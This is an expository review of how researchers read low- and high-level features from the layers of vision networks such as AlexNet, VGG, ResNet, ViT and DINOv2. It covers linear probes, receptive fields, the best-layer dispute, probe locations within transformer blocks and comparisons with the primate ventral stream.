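# Reading low-level and high-level features from the layers of vision networks: methods, reliability and the comparison with visual cortex

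## Layers, visual features and ways of reading them

An image-recognition network is a program that takes the pixels of a picture as numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the output of earlier ones. In a classifier, the last layer holds one score for every category on a fixed list, such as "apple" or "digital clock". Researchers call the numbers computed by the layers before it *activations*. Nobody decides in advance what an activation should represent. Training adjusts the network's weights until the final scores are right on a large labelled collection, often ImageNet with its 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and the activations take whatever form produces those scores.

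The usual account is that early layers of a vision network detect edges and colours and late layers detect objects. Neuroscientists give a similar account of the visual areas of the primate brain. Testing either account requires a *readout*, which is any procedure that recovers a property of the image, or a part of the network's computation, from internal activations. It also requires a measure of *depth*, a layer's position between input and output, often given as a percentage of all layers.

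### One photograph, two architectures

Suppose AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, processes a photograph of a red apple on a table. It takes in the image at 227 by 227 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2015) lists the size of every layer after this input. The first layer has 96 filters, which are small grids of weights. The layer places each filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value under it, adds the products and replaces a negative sum with zero. A filter with positive weights on its left half and negative weights on its right half gives a large number wherever a bright region borders a darker one to its right, for instance along one side of the apple.

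The filter moves across the picture four pixels at a time, producing a map of 55 by 55 values. *Pooling* then keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the map to 27 by 27. The second layer's 256 filters take the pooled maps as input, so one of them can detect a corner by combining a vertical edge with a horizontal one. After the fifth convolutional layer and a last round of pooling, a 6 by 6 grid with 256 values at each position represents the picture of the apple. Two fully connected layers of 4,096 values each follow, in which every value depends on the whole layer before it. The final layer then produces the 1,000 category scores. A *unit*, or artificial neuron, is one filter with its map, or one value in a fully connected layer.

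The region of the image that can affect a unit's value at one position is its *receptive field*. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives its width for a network with a single path from input to output:

$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of the filter or pooling window in layer $l$, and $s_i$ is the stride, the number of positions by which layer $i$ moves its window at each step. Two layers with filters three wide and a stride of 1 give a receptive field 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 pixels wide. With a stride of 2 in the first layer, the width is 7 pixels, because each step in the second layer now spans two pixels of the image. *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity* (Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues, 2017) reports widths of 7, 27, 75, 107 and 139 pixels for the five convolutional layers of the classifier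 VGG-M. The progression from edges to objects is partly a result of this increase in width, since no legible face fits into 7 pixels and no training could therefore produce a face detector in the first layer.

The formula gives only an outer limit, because a pixel at the centre of the receptive field reaches the unit through far more paths than a pixel at the rim. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) shows how this concentrates influence near the centre. In one dimension, with $n$ layers of filters two wide and all weights equal to one, the number of paths from pixel $t$ is the binomial coefficient $\binom{n}{t}$, which approaches a bell curve as $n$ grows. The width of this curve, which sets the size of the effective field, grows with $\sqrt{n}$, while the full field grows with $n$. The effective share of the field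 therefore shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. In simulations, the exponents for the width and the share were 0.56 and −0.43, close to the theoretical 0.5 and −0.5. Training tends to widen the effective field.

A vision transformer handles the same apple differently. In the design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced, the network cuts the picture into squares, typically 16 by 16 pixels. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 of them. A linear map turns each square into a vector, 768 numbers long in the ViT-Base model, and the network adds a learned vector that marks the square's position. The vector that represents one square at a given layer is a *patch token*. One further vector, the *class token*, belongs to no square; its final state feeds the classifier. The 197 vectors then go through 12 identical blocks:

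$$\mathbf{z}'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}_{\ell-1})) + \mathbf{z}_{\ell-1}, \qquad \mathbf{z}_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}'_\ell)) + \mathbf{z}'_\ell$$

$\mathbf{z}_\ell$ is the set of all vectors after block $\ell$, and LN rescales each of them. MSA is *self-attention*, the step in which tokens exchange information. For each token, it computes weights over all the tokens and uses them to mix vectors derived from those tokens. The MLP, a small two-layer network, processes each token separately. The plus sign matters most for readouts, because it means that a block adds its results to the vectors it received instead of replacing them. This running sum is the *residual stream*. Before the final rescaling, the apple's vectors equal the initial ones plus the outputs of 24 sub-layers.

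The geometric argument therefore fails for transformers, because attention spans the whole picture from the first block. A patch token from the apple's stem may already contain information about the table. The vectors also keep the same length throughout, so the network does not have to discard detail, whereas AlexNet does because its maps shrink. A colour signal in the residual stream stays there unless a later block cancels it. "Fifty per cent depth" can be computed for both kinds of network, but it does not refer to the same amount of processing in each.

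### Low, middle and high levels

A *low-level* feature is a property computable from a small patch of pixels, such as orientation, colour or contrast. A *high-level* feature is a property of an object or scene, such as its category, that stays the same when many pixels change. For example, an apple is still an apple when it is turned over or the light dims. *Mid-level* is a loose term for features in between, such as textures, curves and object parts.

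Rafegas and colleagues found roughly this sequence in VGG-M. For each unit, they averaged up to 100 of the image crops that excited it most, giving more weight to crops with stronger responses. The averages show oriented edges in the first layer and textures, blobs, bars and curves in the second. From the third layer on, they show flowers, cars, dog faces and human faces at various sizes. Some averages are blurry because their crops have little in common.

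The borders between levels are conventions, though. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) used images of a large letter made of many copies of a small one, and labelled the large letter "shape" and the small one "texture", so an H counts as shape or texture depending on its size. Rafegas and colleagues found a unit in the second layer of VGG-M that is highly selective for digital clocks. Its receptive field is 27 pixels wide, so it presumably responds to some local pattern that few other categories share, perhaps the lit segments of a digit. The unit could be classed as either low-level or high-level.

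Even a probe for colour, which seems a clearly low-level property, can rely on high-level features. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) trained linear probes (linear classifiers fitted to the frozen activations of one layer) to name an object's usual colour from greyscale photographs with evened-out brightness. For kinds of object absent from the probe's training data, the best layer of DINOv2-B, a vision transformer trained without labels, gave 43.8% accuracy, compared with 77.0% for the same procedure on colour photographs and about 14% for always guessing the most common colour. A grey photograph of a banana contains no yellow, so the probe must have relied on texture, form or something close to object identity. When Chen and colleagues converted pictures of falsely coloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, to grey, probes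 could still recover the usual colour but not the false one.

### Three claims inside the word "hierarchy"

Neuroscientists use "hierarchy" in several distinct senses, as Gardner, McCarthy and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model*, point out, and they warn that leaving the sense unstated invites overinterpretation. Writing about artificial networks has the same problem. At least three claims travel together:

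1. *Order*: simple properties become readable at a shallower depth than categories do.
2. *Loss*: simple properties become less readable in later layers.
3. *Composition*: the network computes its later features from its earlier ones, a dog's face from eyes, fur and a snout.

There is good evidence that convolutional classifiers progress from low-level to high-level features. *Prune and distill* (2022), which compared rat visual cortex with the classifier VGG-16, measured how much information single units carry about image category. This information stayed low for about half the network's depth, rose through the last convolutional layers and jumped in the fully connected ones. Information about several simpler properties peaked in early layers. In a copy of the network with random weights, category information showed no trend across layers, so the late rise comes from training, not from the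 arrangement of layers.

The evidence for loss is more mixed. Rafegas and colleagues classed 40% of first-layer units in VGG-M as colour-selective, 30% in the second layer and about 20% in deeper ones, so colour selectivity declined but did not disappear. Some decline also occurs without training. Hermann and Lampinen found that colour, shape and texture all became harder to decode through the fully connected layers of an untrained AlexNet. Before attributing a decline in a trained network to training, researchers therefore need a *random-weight control*, which applies the same readout to an untrained network of the same architecture.

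Every late activation in AlexNet is a function of the layer before it, so late features are trivially composed of earlier activations. The more interesting claim is that they are composed of recognisable features. Curves of readability against depth cannot establish this, because edges could be readable early and dogs late even in a network that computes "dog" from activations with no simple description. In a transformer even the trivial claim is weaker, because a late block can draw on what the patch embedding put into the residual stream without going through the blocks in between.

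### Four findings about one colour

"Layer 5 encodes colour" can mean four things. Colour may be *present*, meaning that some decoder, however complex, could recover it. It may be *linearly decodable*, meaning that a linear probe can recover it on held-out images better than a stated baseline. The network may *use* it, meaning that changing the colour information would change the network's output. Or an *identifiable unit* may carry it. Linear decodability implies presence, but a property can be present without being linearly decodable. For example, Hermann and Lampinen built inputs with a property defined by an exclusive-or (true when exactly one of two conditions holds). The input fully determines this property, but no linear classifier can extract it.

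Dosovitskiy and Brox tested what information each layer of AlexNet retains by training a separate decoder network for each layer to rebuild photographs from its activations. The rebuilt pictures kept their colours even when the decoder had only the last layer to work from. When the activations came from greyscale images, the same method put plausible colours on sky, sea and grass, because it had learned what photographs usually look like. But when Dosovitskiy and Brox changed the hue of a red apple to green and to blue, the reconstructions from the last layer changed to match, which would not have happened if the decoder had relied only on the usual colour of apples. Most of the information was in the small scores of categories that AlexNet had not predicted. Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi had earlier inverted the same kind of network in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by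 Inverting Them* (2014) by searching for an image whose activations match a given set. According to Dosovitskiy and Brox, that method loses colour completely in the higher layers, so failing to recover a feature with one method is weak evidence that the layer lacks it.

A probe can easily decode a property that is useless for the network's task. Hermann and Lampinen rendered shapes in random textures and colours and trained networks to classify only the shape. Before training, a linear probe could read colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Training on shape lowered the probe's accuracy but left it above chance, although colour was unrelated to the correct answer.

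The simplest way to test whether a classifier uses colour is to remove colour from its input. Rafegas and colleagues report that VGG-M's top prediction was wrong for 27.5% of a set of ImageNet photographs in colour and 51.1% of the same photographs in grey. Part of that increase may come from *distribution shift*, the difference between the images a network learned from and those in the test, because VGG-M had trained on colour pictures. *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition* (Singh, Bay and Mirabile, 2020) added a third condition, in which the colour channels were swapped to produce pictures such as blue strawberries. Across six datasets, ordinarily trained networks did best with true colours, worse with grey and worst with false colours, which suggests that wrong colours actively mislead them. However, the false-colour images were also further from the training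 set by the one statistical distance that Singh and colleagues computed, so distribution shift may contribute to this result too. It is harder to attribute their other result to distribution shift: the drop in accuracy varied a lot between datasets, and it shrank when the network started from ImageNet weights or trained on randomly recoloured images. How much a network relies on colour therefore depends on its training. Changing the input does not identify which layer's colour signal the classifier depends on.

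A unit that responds selectively to a feature, such as the fourth-layer unit in VGG-M that responds to red mushrooms, may not be where the network represents that feature. A probe can read a property from hundreds of units together even if none of them is selective for it, and a selective unit may be dispensable. Studies that delete units disagree about how much selective units matter. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reviews several. In one, deleting a class-selective unit reduced accuracy on certain categories, not always the unit's own, but gains on others left overall accuracy unchanged. Bolei Zhou and colleagues argue in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) that overall accuracy is the wrong measure, and that selectivity predicts fairly well how much a unit matters to a particular category.

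### The ventral stream

In the primate brain, object recognition depends on the *ventral stream*, a sequence of cortical areas that runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to inferotemporal cortex (IT), which is divided into TEO and TE. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats in the late 1950s and later studied monkeys. They found cells that fire for a bar or edge at one orientation and much less for others. *Simple cells* respond only when the edge is in a particular place, while *complex cells* tolerate a shift, rather as a pooled filter does. Further along the stream, as Gardner and colleagues summarise, receptive fields grow and the preferred patterns become more complicated. Cells in V4 respond to the curvature of a piece of an object's outline, and cells in TEO and posterior TE respond to combinations of such pieces. In humans, a region of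 the ventral temporal cortex responds selectively to faces. At this level of description, the ventral stream clearly resembles a convolutional network. Researchers test whether the resemblance holds layer by layer with regressions that predict recorded brain responses from a network's activations.

The order of the areas also has an anatomical basis. In 1991 Daniel Felleman and David Van Essen ranked the macaque's visual areas by the cortical layers in which the connections between them start and end, a pattern that distinguishes ascending from descending connections. Most of the connections run both ways, and others run sideways within an area. AlexNet and the vision transformer have no descending connections, so activity in their third layer can't depend on their fifth. In cortex, an early cell's response can depend on more than its own patch of the image. Some V2 cells that respond to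 an edge also signal which side of it belongs to the figure, which often can't be determined from a small patch. Researchers still disagree about how much vision depends on descending signals. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* (Peters, DiCarlo and colleagues, 2024) was written by researchers drawn about equally from two camps. One camp holds that vision is largely a feedforward filter that removes irrelevant variation, and the other that the brain tests hypotheses about the scene against the incoming data, often with top-down predictions. They agreed that the primate brain's algorithm is unknown and may combine both approaches.

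## Linear probes trained at each layer

A linear probe is a linear classifier fitted to one layer's activations for a set of labelled images. It is about the simplest readout that involves training. Fitting a probe at every layer gives a *depth profile*, a curve of held-out accuracy against depth. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed the method for monitoring a whole network and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points.

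### Fitting a probe

Let $h_k$ be the vector of activations at layer $k$ for one image. The probe computes

$$f_k(h_k) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b)$$

where $W$ holds one row of weights for each category and $b$ one offset. The softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training looks for the $W$ and $b$ that minimise the cross-entropy loss over $N$ labelled images:

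$$\mathcal{L}_k = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \left[f_k\big(h_k^{(i)}\big)\right]_{y_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct label of image $i$, so the loss is low when the probe gives that label a high probability. The loss is convex in $W$ and $b$, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Training the probe does not change the network, because no gradients are passed back into it. The labels can be the network's own categories or any other annotated property, such as colour or position.

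Early convolutional layers produce so many activations that a probe reading all of them would be impractically large. AlexNet's first layer produces 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400 values, so a probe for 1,000 categories would need about 290 million weights. The early layers of Inception v3 have a few million values each, and a single probe there would take up more storage than the network. A probe that large could also memorise its training images. Alain and Bengio therefore gave each Inception v3 probe a fixed random sample of 1,000 values. For ResNet-50, the other large classifier they examined, they pooled each channel's map down to one number.

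On ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the ResNet-50 probes went from 99% error at the input to 31% after the last block:

| Channels per block | Blocks | Probe error, first to last block |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1–3 | 94% to 88% |
| 512 | 4–7 | 87% to 76% |
| 1,024 | 8–13 | 77% to 51% |
| 2,048 | 14–16 | 41% to 31% |

Because of the pooling, the deeper probes had up to eight times as many input values as the shallow ones. This explains at most part of the trend, because error fell within every row of the table, where the width is constant, and changed by only one percentage point at two of the three doublings in width. The third doubling came with a drop of ten points, the largest between any two blocks. Inception v3 showed a similarly smooth improvement after two weeks of training, but the comparison between its layers is rougher, since the 1,000 values used were a quarter of those available at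 some locations and a tiny fraction of the 426,320 at another. Alain and Bengio acknowledged that they had found no fair way to correct for this difference.

The training objective makes only the last layer linearly separable, so the gradual improvement across earlier layers is a by-product, and it does not always occur. Alain and Bengio built a deliberately excessive 128-layer network with a shortcut past the first half. The network learned to classify handwritten digits, but probes on the bypassed layers showed no useful signal.

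### Less information, higher accuracy

The rise in accuracy can look paradoxical, because a layer's only source of information about the image is the layer before it. The *data processing inequality* makes this exact. If $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The full state of a late layer therefore can't contain more information about the image, or about its category, than the full state of an earlier one. But a linear probe measures only the information that a weighted sum can extract, and this can grow while the total shrinks.

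A network with two inputs gives a simple example. The first input, $x_1$, is 1 if a patch on the left of the image is bright and 0 if it is dark. The second, $x_2$, is the same for a patch on the right. The label is 1 when exactly one patch is bright, which is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the two inputs. The four combinations of inputs are equally common.

A linear probe on the inputs computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ and should give a positive number for label 1 and a negative one for label 0. The two images with label 0 require $b < 0$ and $w_1 + w_2 + b < 0$, which add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2b < 0$. The two with label 1 require $w_1 + b > 0$ and $w_2 + b > 0$, which add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$. No choice of $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ satisfies both. Some lines classify three of the four images correctly, but minimising the cross-entropy sets the weights to zero, and the probe then gives every image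 a probability of one half of having label 1.

Now add a hidden layer with two units that replace negative sums with zero:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Label | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_1 - 2h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The hidden layer makes the label easier to read, because the weighted sum $h_1 - 2h_2$ equals the label and a linear probe therefore makes no mistakes. But the layer also loses information. The four equally likely inputs carry 2 bits, whereas the hidden layer has three possible states, with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼, which carry 1.5 bits. The lost half bit records which patch is bright when only one is. A probe for "the left patch is bright" would always be right at the input, but no decoder could exceed 75% accuracy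 from the hidden layer.

A transformer block does not have to make this trade-off because it can write $h_1$ and $h_2$ into spare dimensions of the residual stream, alongside $x_1$ and $x_2$.

The inequality also holds only for a layer's full state. A part or summary of that state, such as a pooled map, a sample of 1,000 values or a single token, can gain information with depth as the network moves information into it from elsewhere.

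### Properties with different profiles

Alain and Bengio probed for the categories on which they had trained their networks, so probe accuracy would be expected to rise through to the last layer. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, compared a property of that kind with a simpler one. They trained several copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on a tenth of ImageNet and fitted yes-or-no probes at a range of layers. One set of probes separated images of snakes, pooled from 17 ImageNet categories, from other images. The other detected *high-low frequency* boundaries, where a finely detailed region meets a smooth one, such as fur against a plain background.

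Probe accuracy for snakes rose throughout the network. Accuracy for high-low frequency boundaries was highest in the intermediate layers and comparatively low at both ends. Konz and colleagues suggest that later layers absorb the boundary signal into features closer to the categories. The profiles fit the claims that simple properties become readable earlier and that they become less readable later.

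The evidence for the second profile is thin, however. The validation set for high-low frequency had only 20 images, so each image changes the accuracy by five percentage points. For the positive examples, Konz and colleagues used the ImageNet photographs that most excited certain units in a fairly early layer of another network, InceptionV1. A property picked out by units at one depth may well be easiest to read at a similar depth in other networks. They also note that a probe might do well by detecting object boundaries in general. The snake profile is based on more images (170 for validation), but its labels come from the training categories, which Konz and colleagues suggest may explain the steady rise.

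They also estimated which of the network's training images contributed most to each probe's predictions. For snake probes at an early layer, these images had textures common on snakes, while for deeper probes they showed whole snakes. The early and late points on the snake curve may therefore measure different features, even though both are labelled "snake". Similarly, a probe for an object's usual colour can succeed on grey photographs by detecting the object's identity.

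### The dispute over the best layer

The last layer of a classifier trained for one task is the obvious best layer to read for that task. Many current vision models have no single task. Users of DINOv2, for example, train small classifiers on its frozen activations for whatever they need, so they must choose which layer to read. The results also bear on the idea of a hierarchy, because if a small classifier does worse on the final layer than on a middle one, the later layers have made the information it needs harder to read.

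Oscar Skean and colleagues reported in 2025 that middle layers of language models often outperform the final layer. Among vision models, they saw this only in AIM, which is trained autoregressively to predict an image piece by piece. The final layer was best in the supervised vision transformer (ViT) and in DINOv2, and they attributed the difference to autoregressive training. Results in two other 2025 papers conflict with this conclusion. In *Perception Encoder*, Daniel Bolya and colleagues found the best image representations in intermediate layers of contrastive models, which learn to match images with their captions. Arnas Uselis and Seong Joon Oh found that intermediate layers also outperformed the final layer in ViT, particularly under distribution shift.

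*Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, 2026) traced the disagreement to the test images. Skean and colleagues had tested their vision models only on ImageNet, which was part of those models' training data. Odonnat and colleagues took a ViT with 86 million parameters, trained on a larger version of ImageNet, and probed it on 11 other datasets. The final layers did well on photographs of flowers, but on small photographs with added speckle noise, accuracy peaked in the middle layers and then fell. When they fine-tuned the network on each dataset (continued its training on that data) and probed it again, accuracy rose towards the final layers on every dataset.

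They conclude that distribution shift is the primary cause of weak final layers. The fine-tuning test supports this less firmly than it may seem, because fine-tuning both makes the images familiar and trains the final layers on the labels that the probe has to predict. A final layer trained on those labels should do well whatever had been wrong with it before. The ranking of datasets by shift is also indirect. It relies on accuracy after fine-tuning, which could be lower for noisy pictures because they are harder to classify as well as less familiar.

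A later experiment avoids the problem with the labels. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, trained probes on Cifar10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and tested them on copies of its test images with five types of corruption at three levels of severity. The categories and networks stayed the same throughout. As severity increased, the best place to probe moved to shallower layers, and its advantage over the final output grew. Because the probes were trained on uncorrupted images and tested on corrupted ones, the experiment shows that probes on middle layers are more robust to corruption. It doesn't establish why a probe trained and tested on unfamiliar images should also work best on middle layers.

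Earlier work on classifiers suggests two possible mechanisms. In *neural collapse*, the final layer's activations for all images of a category converge towards a single point. If a network has learned "bird" as one category and its final layer maps all birds to nearly the same vector, a probe for species has little left to separate, although an earlier layer still distinguishes a finch from a gull. In the *tunnel effect*, later layers compress activations that were already linearly separable, which hurts performance on unfamiliar data. Both mechanisms fit the results, but researchers have studied them mostly in networks trained for a single task.

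Under this explanation, the competing findings of 2025 are largely compatible. The final layer tends to be best when the images and categories resemble those used in training, and earlier layers do relatively better as the resemblance weakens.

### Eight places to read from in each block

All of these comparisons treat a transformer block as a single layer and read the residual stream after it. But a block has several internal stages, and the later study by Odonnat and colleagues probed eight of them in every block. It covered 15 models with 22 million to 7 billion parameters: three supervised ViTs, four DINOv2 models, four DINOv3 models and four autoregressive AIMv2 models. The 18 datasets included flowers, pets, textures, aircraft, satellite images, sketches, corrupted photographs, camera-trap images of animals and microscope images of cells. Probing eight locations in each of the models'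 340 blocks on all 18 datasets took 48,960 evaluations, and the corruption tests on Cifar10 brought the total to nearly 90,000.

For each of the 270 pairs of model and dataset, Odonnat and colleagues looked for the layer and location with the highest accuracy. The locations appear below in the order in which a block computes them:

| Location in the block | Share of the 270 pairs in which it was best |
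|---|---|
| Rescaled input to attention | 6.3% |
| Output of attention | 7.4% |
| Residual stream after attention | 3.7% |
| Rescaled input to the MLP | 9.3% |
| First linear layer of the MLP | 0.4% |
| Feedforward activation | 64.8% |
| Output of the MLP | 2.2% |
| Residual stream after the block (usual choice) | 5.9% |

The *feedforward activation* is the output of the MLP's nonlinear function. The MLP's first linear layer lengthens each token's vector, usually to four times its original length. The nonlinear function then pushes most negative values close to zero, and the second linear layer shrinks the vector back to its original length.

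To measure what the choice of location is worth, Odonnat and colleagues compared every accuracy with that of the residual stream after the last block. If $g(\ell, m)$ is the difference in percentage points at layer $\ell$ and location $m$, three maxima separate the effect of depth from that of location:

$$G_{\text{layer}} = \max_{\ell}\, g(\ell, \text{block output}), \quad G_{\text{module}} = \max_{m}\, g(\text{last}, m), \quad G_{\text{joint}} = \max_{\ell, m}\, g(\ell, m)$$

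The joint gain reached about ten points in some cases. Changing the location within the last block generally helped more than changing the layer while staying on the residual stream. For the models with 307 million parameters, the joint gain averaged 4.4 points for ViT, 2.4 for DINOv2, 1.7 for DINOv3 and 1.8 for AIMv2. Most of the best locations were in the second half of the network, and the last block was the most common.

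The advantage of intermediate layers was clearest for Quickdraw, a collection of simple line drawings. For the 307-million-parameter DINOv2 model, probe accuracy was 59.6% at the final output and 68.0% at the best location. The joint gain grew with the difficulty of the dataset, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Part of that correlation follows from the way Odonnat and colleagues defined difficulty, as the error of the usual probe, because a probe with 99.6% accuracy can gain at most 0.4 points. The gains also tended to be smaller in model families trained on more image data, which is consistent with the distribution-shift explanation. Odonnat and colleagues call these patterns observational, since the families also differ in architecture and training objective.

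Odonnat and colleagues state that they picked the best location by its accuracy on the test set, which limits what the 64.8% can support. A model with 24 blocks offers 192 candidates, and the highest of 192 noisy scores will overstate that location's true accuracy. On the corrupted photographs, with 2,000 test images, the standard error of an accuracy near 80% is about 0.9 points, so a one-point gain there could be luck. The 8.4-point gain on Quickdraw, which has 34,500 test images, is too large to be luck. Selection noise also can't explain why one location dominated. Each of the eight locations in a block had the same number of candidates in each model, so chance alone would have given each a share of about 12.5%.

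The same problem affects Odonnat and colleagues' recommendation to read the feedforward activation of the last block, because they chose this rule after seeing the test results on the same 18 datasets. The rule beat the usual probe in 63.7% of the 270 pairs and recovered 41.9% of the joint gain on average, but on the smallest ViT, average accuracy fell from 61.8% to 55.2%. Choosing the location on a validation set, or testing the rule on new datasets, would give a fairer estimate of its value.

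The other limit is width. In the ViT with 307 million parameters, the residual stream has 1,024 values per token and the feedforward activation 4,096, so a probe on the activation has four times as many weights. Odonnat and colleagues did check for this. The MLP's first linear layer is exactly as wide as the activation, and they compared the two in the last block of the 307-million-parameter models:

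| Model | Block output | First linear layer of the MLP | Feedforward activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 66.0% | 64.3% | 68.2% |
| DINOv2 | 78.0% | 77.7% | 79.3% |
| DINOv3 | 79.8% | 79.1% | 80.2% |
| AIMv2 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 80.2% |

The extra weights alone don't help, since the first linear layer averaged below the narrower block output in every family. But this control equalises only the number of weights, not the distinctions a probe can draw with them. The first linear layer only takes weighted sums of the 1,024 values that enter the MLP. Its 4,096 outputs therefore lie in a space of at most 1,024 dimensions, and any distinction a linear probe can draw from them could also be drawn by a linear probe on the MLP's input. Likewise, in the XOR example, the sums $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ are no more use to a probe than the original inputs, and the label becomes readable only when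 the hidden units replace negative values with zero.

The nonlinear step lets the activation spread over many more dimensions, and perhaps almost any nonlinear expansion to 4,096 values would have raised accuracy. A stronger control would pass the block output through a random linear layer of the same width and the same nonlinear function, then probe the result. Another would compress the activation to 1,024 dimensions before probing it. Until someone runs such a test, it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from features the MLP learned and how much from the expansion itself.

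The result is also weak evidence of what the network uses. The MLP's second linear layer maps 4,096 values back to 1,024, and whatever this map discards can't affect any later computation. A probe on the activation may succeed by reading the discarded part. This matters to someone who wants to know what the network represents at that depth and passes on, but not to someone who wants good features for a new task.

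### Class token, averaged patches or single patches

A probe takes one vector per image, but a vision transformer produces about 200 at every layer. The choice among them can change how probe accuracy varies with depth, even in the same network.

The class token starts out as the same learned vector for every image. A probe on it can therefore do no better than chance at the input, and its accuracy improves only as attention moves information from the patches into the token. A steep rise in the probe's accuracy across layers reflects both the computation of a feature and its transfer to the token. If a colour probe on the class token fails in an early block, the patch tokens in that block may still contain all the colour information.

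Averaging all patch tokens gives a probe information from the whole image even at the first layer, but it discards how the patches were arranged. For a photograph of an apple on a table, the averaged tokens of the first layers describe little more than an average patch, in which the edges on the apple's left and right sides may partly cancel. A probe for the apple's position will do poorly on this average unless the tokens themselves already encode position. Small objects are also harder to detect, because one that covers 4 of 196 patches contributes about 2% of the average.

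A single patch token works well for probing local properties. A probe can read the orientation of the apple's edge from a token at that edge, and the colour red from a token at the apple's centre, without including tokens from the table. But attention mixes information between tokens, so a probe's success at one patch doesn't prove that the property came from that patch.

The earlier of the two studies by Odonnat and colleagues read the class token, whereas the later one averaged the patch tokens, partly because AIMv2 has no class token. Both included an 86-million-parameter ViT trained on the same version of ImageNet, and both found weaker final layers on noisy images, so that finding doesn't depend on the pooling. On photographs with speckle noise, accuracy at the best location was 63.35% with the class token and 70.6% with averaged patches. Other settings also changed, so the whole difference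 can't be attributed to pooling.

Pooling may also contribute to the success of the feedforward activation. Suppose a unit has the value +1 at a patch that contains the apple's stem and −1 at a patch of plain table. The average is zero, so a probe can't detect the stem from it. If the nonlinear step first sets the −1 to zero, the average is positive and a probe can detect the stem. Pooling can't be the entire explanation, because the activation also did well when Odonnat and colleagues read only the class token, without pooling. It was the best of the eight locations on 7 of 11 datasets, and all seven consisted of corrupted photographs, clip art or sketches. It scored one to four points higher than the block output on these datasets, but five to seven points lower on ordinary photographs of flowers, pets and the Cifar10 categories.

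### Combining layers

Choosing one layer is unnecessary if a probe can read all of them. Ciernik, Morik and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, take the class token and the average patch token from every layer, which gives 24 vectors for a model with 12 layers, and train a small attention module to combine them. In simplified form, with a single attention head, the module computes

$$h_{\text{fused}} = \sum_{j} \alpha_j\, V h_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot K h_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_i \exp(q \cdot K h_i / \sqrt{d})}$$

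where $h_j$ is one of the vectors, $K$ and $V$ are learned matrices, $d$ is the length of the vectors that $K$ produces, and $q$ is a learned query that all images share. The weight $\alpha_j$ sets how much vector $j$ contributes. A linear classifier then reads the combined vector, while the vision model stays frozen.

Ciernik and colleagues tested small, base and large versions of three model families: supervised ViT, DINOv2 and CLIP, which learns from images and their captions. Over 20 datasets, the fused probe was on average 5.54 percentage points more accurate than a linear probe on the final class token. The extra layers may not account for all of that gain, because the fused probe also reads patches, has more parameters and can weight its inputs differently for each image. On the three base models, a linear classifier on the concatenated vectors also improved as more layers were added,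 so some of the benefit comes from the additional layers. In that comparison, the attention module over all layers had the highest median gain.

The learned weights roughly indicate which layers are useful for a task. The module put most weight on late layers for datasets of natural images, and gave more weight to intermediate layers, particularly their averaged patches, for specialised and structural datasets. This agrees with the results on distribution shift from single-layer probes. The weights are harder to interpret than a probe's accuracy because the same signal may be available at many layers of a residual stream, and the module need not weight those layers equally. A layer with a low weight may contain everything the task requires but be redundant given the others.

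## Controls and interventions that test a probe's result

A probe can be accurate for reasons that have little to do with the network. It may have learned the task from its own training labels. It may rely on another property that often occurs with the intended one, for example by recognising bananas instead of the colour yellow. In a wide layer it may overfit, which distorts comparisons with narrower layers. Even when a layer contains the property, later layers may not use it. Researchers have developed checks for all four problems, mostly for language models, where a typical probe predicts a word's grammatical role.

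### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. Their probes read the activations of ELMo, an early language model, and assigned each word one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison they built a *control task*. Every distinct word receives a random part of speech and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "dog" might count as an adverb in every sentence. Grammar is no help here. A probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. *Selectivity* is the difference between the two accuracies:

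$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

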